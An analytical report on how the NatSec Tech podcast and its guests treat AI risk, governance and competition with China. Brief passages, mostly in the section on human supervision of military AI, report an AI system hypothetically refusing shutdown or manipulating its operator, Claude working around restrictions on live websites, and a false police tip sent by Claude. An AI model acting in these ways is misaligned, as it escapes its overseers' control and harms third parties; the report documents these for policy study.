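# How Jeanne Meserve's NatSec Tech podcast treats AI safety, risk and governance

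## The podcast, its publisher and its subjects

*NatSec Tech* is an interview podcast on technology and national security, hosted by the American journalist Jeanne Meserve. Its publisher is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The guests are mostly officials, retired officers, executives and researchers, and they discuss drones, satellites, fusion power, China and Pentagon procurement. AI comes up more often than any other technology. Most of the AI episodes are billed as conversations about using the technology, and a few as conversations about its risks.

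### Format and host

A typical episode is a conversation of 25 to 35 minutes with one or two guests. Episodes since August 2023 have ranged from under six minutes to 45 minutes. The longest features Schmidt, speaking in April 2025 about AI and biotechnology. SCSP promises a new episode on the first and third Wednesday of each month, but the pace varies. In June and July 2024, episodes came out weekly, and many of them were recorded at SCSP's AI Expo for National Competitiveness. At least thirteen episodes since August 2023 come from SCSP's conferences.

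The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)'s *NatSec Tech Episode One* is an undated 26-minute conversation in which Meserve and Mac Thornberry discuss how to connect national security to the concerns of ordinary Americans. Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, sits on SCSP's board of advisers. Episode 18 came out on 16 August 2023, and the show then ran every two weeks. If it had kept that schedule from the start, it began around the end of 2022.

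The show added video to its audio format with episode 100, on 15 April 2026. SCSP had tried video once before, for five episodes in November and December 2023. By 13 May 2026 the show had reached episode 102, an 18-minute interview about drones and military procurement. The number in an episode's title is the more reliable one for looking it up, because SCSP's feed tags episodes 19 to 85 with a number one lower.

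Meserve spent much of her career as a television news correspondent, first for ABC News and then for CNN, where she covered homeland security. In 2005 she reported from New Orleans on the flooding after Hurricane Katrina. She conducts the interviews on *NatSec Tech*.

### The organisation behind it

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 to advise it and the president on what AI meant for American security. Schmidt chaired the commission and Ylli Bajraktari ran its staff. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or to compete in an age of AI. The commission closed that October. Schmidt then founded SCSP to continue the work outside government, with money from his own philanthropy, and Bajraktari became its president and chief executive.

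SCSP campaigns for competitiveness, by which it means the ability of the United States and its allies to lead their rivals, above all China, in the most important technologies. The titles of its publications reflect this goal. Bajraktari came on the show in June 2024 to present *Vision for Competitiveness: Mid-Decade Opportunities for Strategic Victory*. In February and March 2025, three consecutive episodes promoted a report from SCSP's commission on fusion energy, subtitled *Enabling 21st Century American Dominance*. SCSP also runs a task force with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, on AI and the future of work.

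The podcast is partly an outlet for this work. About fifteen of the 85 episodes from 18 to 102 present a report, poll, commission or war game that SCSP was involved in. These episodes were most concentrated in October and November 2023, when SCSP staff went through a report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in half a dozen short instalments. One of those, "Governance of Generative AI", is the episode that lasts under six minutes.

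The guests' opinions are not necessarily SCSP's, but SCSP chooses the subjects and invites the guests. It was founded to help the United States win a technological contest, so questions about speed, money and rivals are likely to come up more readily than questions about whether to build a given system at all.

### What the episodes are about

The table sorts the 85 episodes published between 16 August 2023 and 13 May 2026 by main subject. Each episode is counted once, based on its title or, if the title is vague, on the episode description, the short summary that the Special Competitive Studies Project puts in the podcast's feed. Episodes on how the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies use AI count under AI, but those on jobs or schools count under work and education, even when AI prompted the conversation.

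| Main subject | Number | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces, weapons and government innovation | 16 | 30, 41, 53, 58, 62, 66, 67, 72, 73, 83, 84, 86, 92, 94, 96, 102 |
| AI systems and their uses | 16 | 18, 19, 20, 23, 28, 29, 36, 38, 39, 45, 49, 50, 55, 60, 76, 88 |
| Rivalry and alliances between states | 14 | 27, 32, 33, 40, 43, 44, 46, 59, 65, 81, 82, 85, 90, 100 |
| Energy, manufacturing and minerals | 8 | 51, 57, 64, 69, 70, 71, 77, 79 |
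| Biotechnology, space and other technologies | 8 | 21, 26, 48, 54, 56, 74, 75, 93 |
| AI's harms, rules and public acceptance | 7 | 24, 35, 78, 87, 89, 91, 97 |
| Work, education and the economy | 6 | 22, 25, 95, 98, 99, 101 |
| Cyberattacks and espionage | 5 | 31, 34, 61, 63, 68 |
| Anything else | 5 | 37, 42, 47, 52, 80 |

The seven episodes make up about 8 per cent of the 85 and a slightly smaller share of the running time, roughly two and three-quarter hours out of 39. One is the short instalment on governance. The others cover the EU's AI Act, Utah's state office for AI policy, a Gallup poll on American attitudes, deepfakes in business fraud, the overlap of AI with nuclear and biological threats, and the AI summit in New Delhi.

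Another reader might classify some of these episodes differently. Episode 99, with two former governors, is about retraining workers, but its description ends with the view that states should prepare for AI instead of trying to restrict it, which is a position on regulation. Episode 98, with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, raises the prospect of a "technology shock" to the workforce. Adding both brings the total to nine, still about one in ten.

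The seven episodes centred on harms or rules are also clustered in time. After the one on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, the next came in June 2025. The 42 episodes in between centred on other subjects, although during those eighteen months California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. Five of the seven then appeared within nine months. That later cluster may not mean much, since it comes from a handful of bookings, but the long gap is harder to explain by chance.

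Twelve of the 85 episodes mention China, the Chinese or the PRC in their title or description. The word "safety" appears in only one description, for the New Delhi episode, which reports a shift away from "Western-centric safety concerns" towards deploying AI across whole populations.

Only episode 91 comes close to discussing catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes or enables harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Its guest, Dimitri Kusnezov, warns that AI and gene editing have made sophisticated threats easier to create. His concern is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by making weapons, committing fraud or attacking computer networks. The deepfake episode also concerns misuse, but on a smaller scale.

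No description mentions loss of control, the separate worry that AI systems will act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and that nobody will be able to reliably correct or stop them. The descriptions also do not mention alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or safety testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or after its release. They do not mention any executive order on AI or use the term "frontier model", the usual name for one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

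These figures measure programming and are a much weaker guide to what people said on air. Descriptions are seldom longer than three sentences, while half an hour of talk runs to several thousand words. Five descriptions (25, 27, 64, 66 and 72) are blank, and the one for the EU AI Act episode contains little beyond a note that a video version exists. Descriptions can also omit subjects that SCSP considers central. Its general blurb for the show lists export controls among the topics, but none of the 85 descriptions mentions them. An interview about cyberattacks or Pentagon software could easily include ten minutes on AI risk that its description doesn't mention. The count does show how rarely SCSP advertised AI's dangers or the rules for AI as the reason to listen.

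### Who gets invited

A large share of the guests have served in government or the armed forces. They include Jay Raymond, the first head of the US Space Force; Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary; Alex Younger, a former chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service; and Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen, generals who each led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Dragos Tudorache and Eva Maydell, members of the European Parliament, appeared in late 2023. Academics appear regularly, though more often to discuss manufacturing, jobs or emergency management than how AI models behave.

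Twelve of the 85 episode descriptions name SCSP staff, officers or advisers as speakers. Three of those twelve (24, 87 and 97) are among the seven episodes on AI's harms, rules and acceptance, subjects on which an outside critic might have the most to add.

Companies that sell AI, or the chips and services it depends on, account for another group:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose Felipe Millon discussed bringing ChatGPT into the public sector (episode 50).
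- NVIDIA, whose Josh Parker spoke about AI and energy efficiency (64), and its competitor AMD, whose Keith Strier spoke about national control over AI (100).
- Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, and whose Greg Little discussed shipbuilding (79).
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, whose chief executive Horacio Rozanski has appeared twice (47 and 83).
- Liquid AI, a model developer, whose co-founder Ramin Hasani explained its type of neural network (60).

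That makes seven episodes, and a wider definition would include more. Reid Hoffman (19) is a co-founder of the chatbot company Inflection AI. The retired general Paul Nakasone (61) had joined OpenAI's board a few months before his interview, although the episode description mentions only his institute at Vanderbilt University. TruePic, which had a guest on the deepfake episode, sells tools for authenticating images, so it has a commercial interest in the remedy the episode discusses.

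A commercial stake does not make a guest wrong about AI, and some of these conversations had little to do with AI. The stakes matter more, though, because no description names an AI safety organisation as a guest's employer. An AI safety organisation here means a body whose main work is studying or preventing harm from AI systems, such as the evaluator METR or the UK's AI Security Institute. The nearest is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit concerned mainly with nuclear and biological danger, whose work Kusnezov presented in episode 91. A researcher from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, appeared in episode 76 to discuss using AI to forecast geopolitical crises. Many descriptions from 2023 and 2024 give a guest's name without an employer, so a safety researcher may have appeared, but SCSP did not bill any guest as one in the feed.

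## Whether guests take catastrophic risk and loss of control seriously

At least one guest focused on catastrophic misuse. Dimitri Kusnezov, a theoretical physicist and former under secretary for science and technology at the US Department of Homeland Security, discussed AI alongside nuclear and biological threats in episode 91 (December 2025). Loss of control is harder to find on the show. Kusnezov's employer at the time and Eric Schmidt both published warnings about it in 2025, but SCSP's descriptions of the two men's episodes do not mention it.

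### Kusnezov's argument about falling barriers

According to the description of NatSec Tech's *Dimitri Kusnezov on the Opportunities at the Intersection of AI* (2025), Kusnezov argues that two trends are lowering the barriers to creating highly sophisticated threats. Technologies such as AI and gene editing are spreading to many more people, and they are converging, so that progress in one makes another more powerful. He concludes that "fighting technology with technology is the only path forward", though this is SCSP's paraphrase and the wording, including "only", may not be his.

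At the time, Kusnezov led FutureSafe, a programme on AI and other emerging technologies at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI quoted him making a similar point at a meeting of its scientific advisers, warning that "the surprises may come from the blending of different technologies". Governments have long managed nuclear and biological dangers through tight controls. NTI's *AI & Tech* argues that those controls suit a world with few actors and slow change, and that cheaper, more accessible tools now empower start-ups, non-state groups and individuals.

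One concrete example, uranium enrichment, comes from *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the first report from FutureSafe, which NTI published the month before the episode. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, and Kusnezov advised on it. The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is obtaining enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Several interviewees worried that AI could make the unwritten know-how of enrichment easier to acquire, or help researchers recognise dead ends sooner. A small arsenal needs far less enrichment capacity than a civilian power programme, so a secret plant could be small and hard to detect.

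The same interviewees stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. Shaw and colleagues also chose to focus on what adversaries could do to existing nuclear forces, and gave less attention to how AI might help weaker groups acquire a bomb. Their report therefore makes it plausible that the barrier could fall, but doesn't show that it has.

There is more evidence on biology, but it is mixed. NTI cites an April 2025 benchmark in which AI outperformed 94 per cent of PhD-level virologists. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) points to recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Such requests are suspicious,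 but we cannot tell from them whether the users could have done anything with an answer.

Hong and colleagues tested that step from answers to laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The result counts against the idea that AI had already turned beginners into capable laboratory workers. It also limits what can be concluded from the virology benchmark, since a model's high test score doesn't show that it can help someone at the bench.

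The trial is weak evidence against Kusnezov's forecast, though. It used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A study with 153 participants can also miss a modest benefit. And it tested novices, but the people who gain most from AI might be those who already have some training and are stuck on a particular problem.

### Whether defences would arrive in time

Through FutureSafe, NTI plans to use agentic AI, meaning AI systems that act with some autonomy, to measure nuclear and biological risk in real time. An early warning system would track developments in technology and identify dangers before they become crises. NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe* also describes plans for AI tools that detect nuclear proliferation and help verify agreements, with governments, companies and universities as partners. NTI's outline covers aims more than methods, and does not specify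 what data the AI agents would use or how much risk would trigger a warning.

Shaw and colleagues are more specific. They suggest that systems that warn of a nuclear attack run several distinct AI models and combine their outputs by vote, so that an error in one would not set off a false alarm. That should help if the models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar data may well make the same ones. Training data is also a problem because nobody has fought a large-scale nuclear war, so the models would have to be trained partly on artificial examples.

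Shirley Ann Jackson, a former president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed a "digital immune system" for people who work with nuclear weapons. Its operators would plant fake profiles of personnel such as missile launch officers in large commercial databases. If someone began to target the decoys, the real officers would get a warning.

These tools could still arrive too late. An attacker needs only one weapon that works, while a defender has to notice the attack and have a response ready. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center point out that public health systems often identify an outbreak only after it has begun to spread. They think AI, wastewater monitoring and genetic sequencing could shorten the delay. But NTI's *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security* includes a warning that new dangers may arise almost instantaneously from choices made in the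 private sector. If that is right, early warning systems may have very little time to detect them.

Kusnezov comes closest to replying in NTI's blog post *Inside the Lab Powering U.S. National Security*, about his conversation with Kimberly Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The conversation gave him hope that science and technology can advance faster than the dangers do. Budil offered some evidence from drug development, which typically takes about a decade and fails around 90 per cent of the time. Her laboratory has combined computer modelling with experiments, which she told him shortens the process dramatically.

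This answers part of the objection. Faster drug development would leave an engineered disease less time to spread, but a new drug still has to be manufactured and distributed, and faster design does little to speed up those steps. The reply also assumes that somebody will pay for the defences before an attack has shown the need for them. Guerra argues for building layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons become "undeniably advanced" or have been shown to work. The plan is sensible, but it depends on governments acting on a forecast, and NTI's *FutureSafe Innovation Forum* starts from the premise that governments are slow to adapt to new technology.

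If Kusnezov did say "only", he was claiming more than NTI does. NTI's biosecurity team, led by Jaime Yassif, presses governments, companies and scientists to put safeguards on AI tools for biology, which means restricting the technology as well as using it. NTI's September 2026 post *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* says that controlling the risks depends on safeguards and governance growing along with the technology. Kusnezov has since left the organisation, according to NTI's *Dimitri Kusnezov, PhD*.

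Episode 89 is about a much more ordinary form of misuse. Amber Jaycocks of the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet and Mounir Ibrahim of TruePic discussed how criminals defraud businesses with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. The remedies the Special Competitive Studies Project lists are again technical: better authentication, and cryptographic methods for verifying that an image is genuine. The same deepfake techniques could also contribute to a catastrophe. One expert told Shaw and colleagues that fake audio or video of a trusted person could make it harder for a leader to tell what is true when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

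### Schmidt on superintelligence

Unlike engineered viruses, secret enrichment plants and deepfakes, loss of control doesn't require a person who means harm. This is a problem for the plan to fight technology with technology, which assumes that the defensive AI will do what its operators want. If capable systems might stop doing so, deploying more of them could make things better or worse, depending on whether anyone knows how to keep them reliable.

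Judging by the guests' published views, Schmidt, SCSP's chair, is the most likely to have raised catastrophic risk and loss of control. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Fortune (2025) reported that the three warned against running the global AI race like the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs. They called for deterrence, transparency and international cooperation before superhuman AI "spirals out of control", in the magazine's words.

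"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state racing to build such a system endangers every other state, because the state may gain overwhelming power over its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and the system threatens everyone if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and the paper argues that fear of sabotage could deter states from racing. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

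Schmidt took loss of control seriously enough to base a theory of deterrence partly on it, but the theory is mostly about relations between states. Sabotage might delay a dangerous project, but nobody would learn from it how to make a superintelligent system safe. A state that believed it had solved that problem would still have a motive to race.

Episode 75, released about six weeks later, comes from a talk Schmidt gave at SCSP's summit on AI and biotechnology. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt on AI, Biotech, and Global Competition* (2025) lists the rapid progress of AI, its impact on industry and the implications of "underfunded science in the face of intense global competition", but not superintelligence or loss of control. Schmidt may well have discussed them, but a listener who chose the episode from its description would expect to hear that the danger is spending too little on science.

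### Human supervision of military AI

In discussions of military AI, "control" usually means that a person supervises a machine and remains responsible for what it does. Three episodes from the winter of 2023–24 are natural places to look for that idea, but two of their descriptions give little more than the topic. SCSP's *CDAO on the Future of AI* (2023), for episode 36, announces a conversation with two lieutenant colonels, John Desarro and Pedro Ortiz, about the future of AI at the Pentagon. (CDAO is the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.) SCSP's *Clint Hinote and Mick Ryan on Uncrewed Systems* (2024), for episode 41, points listeners to a paper the two guests wrote on how such systems could transform American warfighting. Neither description makes clear how any of the four guests thinks a human should supervise these machines.

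More evidence is available on episode 38, about human-machine teaming, because SCSP had just produced a report on the subject with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The Defense Writers Group (2024), which arranges briefings for journalists, hosted contributors from both organisations that January. RUSI's *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* argues that armed forces should treat the combination of human judgement and technology as central to success. The goal is to deter a war between great powers and, if deterrence fails, to win it.

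That gives people an important role, but the reason is military performance. A commander who keeps humans involved because they improve results has less reason to do so once a machine does better without them, for instance when it has to react faster than a person can. Someone worried about loss of control would want a human to be able to intervene even if that slowed the system down somewhat.

Shaw and colleagues doubt that a human in the loop is enough. They credit the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, SCSP's predecessor, with drawing the attention of Congress and the executive branch to the need for human involvement in nuclear decisions. They agree with that need, but their report grew out of a concern that the human involved may make "good decisions based on bad information". An adversary could feed false data into the systems that inform a president. AI could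 also mislead a president without an adversary's involvement. One interviewee feared that a president would see a polished briefing, generated in an instant, and assume that subordinates had already weighed its contents. People who delegate routine tasks to AI may also lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes.

In these examples the human has formal authority but too little understanding to use it well. Shaw and colleagues also describe misalignment, in which an AI system produces results its users don't want or develops interests that diverge from theirs. Their example is a system that refuses an instruction to turn itself off, or tries to manipulate the person who gave the instruction. This is close to loss of control in the full sense. Kusnezov's own programme had therefore published a description of the problem only weeks before he came on the show. The discussion of misalignment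 takes up a few sentences of a report mainly about threats from hostile states, so he could easily have summarised the report faithfully without mentioning it.

A smaller version of the problem has since occurred in practice. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

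These incidents meet half the definition of loss of control. Claude acted against the intentions of the people responsible for it, but they could still cut off its access. They could do so only once they knew what had happened, which sometimes took a while. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) describes a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. It took two months for the incident to be detected and reported to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

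## What guests say about AI laws, safety testing and international governance

AI developers do most of the testing of their own models, and governments disagree about how much testing the law should require. Dragos Tudorache, a guest on *NatSec Tech*, helped negotiate the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties in advance for almost every industry. Another guest, Margaret Busse, heads the Utah department that set up a small AI office. The office studies one use of AI at a time before recommending rules for it.

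The podcast's feed has no transcripts. SCSP's descriptions outline Busse's position but none of Tudorache's arguments, so the best available guide to his side is the law itself, although its final text was a compromise with national governments.

### The EU AI Act

Tudorache, a former Romanian interior minister, was one of two members who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Gregory Allen introduced the proposed law as the "first of its kind as a horizontal AI regulation" in *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. A horizontal law applies across sectors rather than only to one, such as cars or medical devices.

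The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers according to the harm they could do:

- It bans a few uses outright, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet.
- It classes others as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Developers must manage the risks, keep records, check accuracy and design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it.
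- It requires openness about some other uses. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, for example, and people who publish deepfakes must label them.
- It leaves most remaining uses, such as spam filters, almost free of new duties.

The case for this tiered design is that the same technology can write a shopping list or reject a job applicant, and only the second use needs close supervision. Its weak point is classification, since a company must know which tier it is in before it knows what to do. In *The EU AI Act Risk Tiers and Shifting Gears*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, the hosts and a colleague were still working through draft guidance on classification after the EU had begun revising the timetable.

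General-purpose models fit the tiers badly because their developers cannot foresee every use, and the companies that build products on them cannot easily examine how they work. The Act therefore gives the developers of these models separate duties. They must document the model, pass information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

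The Act sets stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The dangers listed in the Act's preamble include help with biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The law that Tudorache came on the show to discuss therefore covered both catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

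The best argument for making such tests compulsory is that competition discourages voluntary testing. A developer that spends two months looking for dangerous abilities loses two months to a rival that doesn't, so even a company that wants to be careful has a reason to test less. A legal duty removes much of that disadvantage within the EU market.

There are good objections to how the Act does this. Developers run the tests themselves, so the strength of the duty depends on the regulator's ability to check their work. The computing threshold is also crude, because developers can make a smaller model more capable by using better data or by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model first.

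More importantly for this podcast, the Act also does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Much of the AI that Meserve's guests discuss, from targeting software to tools for intelligence analysts, would be outside it even in Europe.

The Special Competitive Studies Project released Tudorache's episode on 13 December 2023, five days after negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act. The episode closed a video series that began in mid-November, so he may have recorded it before the deal, when the testing duties could still have been dropped from the final law. In November, France, Germany and Italy were still pressing for developers of general-purpose models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

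The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

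As a result, people whom an algorithm turns down for a job or loan will wait longer for protection, while the rules closest to catastrophic risk are already enforceable. Someone mainly worried about catastrophic risk might accept that order, but it is much worse for anyone who supported the Act because of its tiers.

Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, appeared in episode 33, two weeks before Tudorache. She had drafted the opinion of the Parliament's industry committee on the Act, so she was well placed to explain it to an American audience. SCSP's description gives her subject only as transatlantic cooperation, which could cover AI rules but also trade, chips or defence.

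### Testing duties in US executive orders

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, took a narrower approach than the EU. It required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, their protections against model theft and the results of their adversarial tests to the federal government. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The order gave the government no power to block a model's release.

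Biden's commerce department also created the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests and examine models. The institute depended on developers' consent, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to review the policies that had followed from it and remove any that hindered American leadership in AI. In June 2025, the commerce department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center remained responsible for evaluating models under voluntary agreements.

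The Special Competitive Studies Project does not mention either president's orders, or the government's testing body under either name, in its descriptions of the 75 episodes released between the day after Biden signed his order and 13 May 2026. Episode 24, a short one on governing generative AI, came out before Biden signed, so it could not have covered the final order.

At least two later guests could have spoken about testing from experience. Gina Raimondo ran the commerce department when it created the AI Safety Institute. Paul Nakasone sat on the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety and can delay a model's release. The Special Competitive Studies Project advertised his October 2024 interview mainly as a conversation about election interference and cyberattacks, but Meserve may have asked either guest about testing.

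### Utah's Office of AI Policy

Busse, the executive director of Utah's Department of Commerce, described a different way to make rules in episode 78, released on 18 June 2025. SCSP's *Margaret Busse on Balancing Innovation and Protection* (2025) lists three aims for the state AI office, which are encouraging innovation, protecting the public, and building "a continuous learning function within government". The first two can easily conflict, because a rule that protects users may also stop a useful product from reaching them. Officials often can't tell in advance which rules will do that, and the third aim is meant to help them find out.

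In 2024, Utah's legislature gave the office an unusual tool for this, a version of what regulators call a sandbox. A company that wants to try an AI product in a legally uncertain area can apply for a temporary agreement with the state. The agreement can reduce any fines or give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty. In return, the state sets conditions on the trial and sees how the product works.

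Mental health chatbots were an early test for AI law. Existing law allows only licensed professionals to practise therapy, but it was unclear how this applied to chatbots. A ban would have taken them away from people who could not find or afford a therapist, while doing nothing would have left those people with chatbots that might give bad advice and companies that might sell what they had confided.

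The office studied the subject and made its first agreement with ElizaChat, a start-up developing a wellbeing app that schools could offer to teenagers. The legislature then passed a law on mental health chatbots, which took effect in May 2025. It requires a chatbot to make clear that it is not human before someone starts using it, whenever they ask, and when they return after a week away. Companies may not sell users' health information or messages, with limited exceptions, or use those messages to target advertising.

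The law also encourages safety testing by giving a company a defence against some legal claims if it files a written safety policy with the state and follows it. Among other things, the policy must provide for involving mental health professionals in development and for testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The benchmark is that a user should face no greater risk than a patient in therapy with a licensed professional. A company can still sell its chatbot without such a policy, but it doesn't get the defence.

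Utah's law is the strongest evidence for Busse's approach. It is short and aimed at specific abuses, and companies can comply with it without redesigning their whole business. A legislature that lacked the study might have chosen a ban, or copied general AI rules that never mention therapy.

SCSP calls the office's work on these chatbots "successful", which was premature. When the episode came out, the law had been in force for about six weeks, too short to know whether users were any safer. The office had also been open for less than a year, and because it relies partly on volunteers for information, it learns least about the companies that prefer to avoid it.

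The method also works better for some risks than others. If a chatbot gives poor advice, officials can observe the problem, correct the rules and limit the damage. Trial and error doesn't work for a model that helps someone release an engineered virus, because the first failure might be the catastrophe. The EU's approach of testing before release makes more sense for that kind of risk, even if some of the tests turn out to be badly designed. The two approaches are compatible, since a state could use Utah's for chatbots while a national government used the EU's for frontier models.

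Busse's episode appeared during a fight over whether states should be able to make such rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. On 1 July, two weeks after the episode, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy.

Supporters of a single national rule have a fair point, since a small company would struggle to follow fifty different laws. But when Congress has not agreed on a rule, suspending the states' laws leaves nothing in their place and cuts short experiments Congress could learn from. According to SCSP, Busse said the Utah office planned to take up deepfakes and AI companions next, and Utah's early experience with both would be useful elsewhere.

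### The New Delhi summit

Governments have also tried to agree on AI internationally through a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The participants, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". More summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

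Rama Elluru, a senior adviser at SCSP, and Eli Sugarman, director of special projects at the Hewlett Foundation, attended the New Delhi meeting and described it to Meserve in episode 97. According to SCSP's *Eli Sugarman and Rama Elluru on the Delhi Summit* (2026), the conversation highlights a shift from safety concerns to "population-scale adoption of technology in the Global South".

Other observers saw the same shift. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference, and as the summit that has moved furthest from safety towards spreading the technology. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), governments discussed safety in terms of existential risk at Bletchley, but in terms of "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. India organised its programme around people, planet and progress. One of the main results was the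 Global AI Impact Commons, a platform to help countries copy and expand uses of AI that have worked elsewhere.

Safety remained on the agenda. Brookings points out that the summit's declaration calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to building trust. Governments can sign that wording much more easily than a commitment about extreme risks, partly because it is compatible with selling more AI. A hospital's diagnostic software can be secure and robust even if nobody has checked whether a frontier model could help make a weapon.

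SCSP's description leaves open whether Elluru and Sugarman welcomed the shift, regretted it or only reported it. The description calls the safety concerns "Western-centric", which makes them sound parochial, but that word may be SCSP's rather than Elluru's or Sugarman's. Elluru's organisation had a stake in adoption. SCSP and ORF America's *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026), written partly to inform the summit, drew on meetings with more than 120 experts in Washington and Delhi. It groups its recommendations under applications, infrastructure, talent and policy, and presents closer cooperation as a way to strengthen both countries. This makes it more likely that Elluru approved of the emphasis on adoption, though she could still have regretted the loss of attention to safety. There is no comparable evidence about Sugarman.

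Poorer countries have good reasons to want a different agenda. Where doctors and teachers are scarce, people are worse off for every year they go without a useful AI tool. These countries' governments also had little say over the models whose extreme risks dominated the first summit, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them.

However, countries outside the West also face these risks. An engineered disease would probably do the most damage in countries with weak health systems. Rapid adoption also makes ordinary testing more necessary. A medical chatbot that works well in English may do worse in a language with little training data, and if it is widely used, a single fault could affect millions of people.

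The summits were never likely to produce a binding testing rule by themselves. Switzerland will host the next one, and the Carnegie Endowment lists the reframing of safety among the questions carried over from New Delhi.

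## How the show weighs safety against competition with China

SCSP treats losing the lead in AI to China as a danger in its own right. Its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, came on the show on 5 June 2024 to present a strategy based on that view. The description of the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Episode 46* (2024) contains almost nothing beyond the strategy's title, so the strategy document is the best guide to his case.

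### Why SCSP fears losing the lead

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) is modelled on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that guided American strategy towards the Soviet Union for four decades. Bajraktari confirmed the connection at a Council on Foreign Relations event. NSC-68 described a world split between two irreconcilable ideologies and called for a military build-up. SCSP likewise calls the contest with China "existential" and groups China with Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "Axis of Disruptors".

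SCSP says that if the United States loses the competition, China would capture trillions of dollars from the next wave of technologies and its technological sphere of influence would span the globe. It also says the US military would lose its technical edge, American access to chips would be at risk, and authoritarian government would spread while democracy retreated. A country that stays ahead can shape the rules for how everyone else uses AI. According to the profile *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, Bajraktari expects the next five years to settle whether the United States or China sets those rules for the coming century.

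People who worry mainly about AI safety have their own reason to take competition with China seriously. American testing rules can bind American developers, and perhaps foreign ones that want American customers. If the most capable models came from Chinese companies serving other markets, the US government would have little influence over how carefully anyone tested them.

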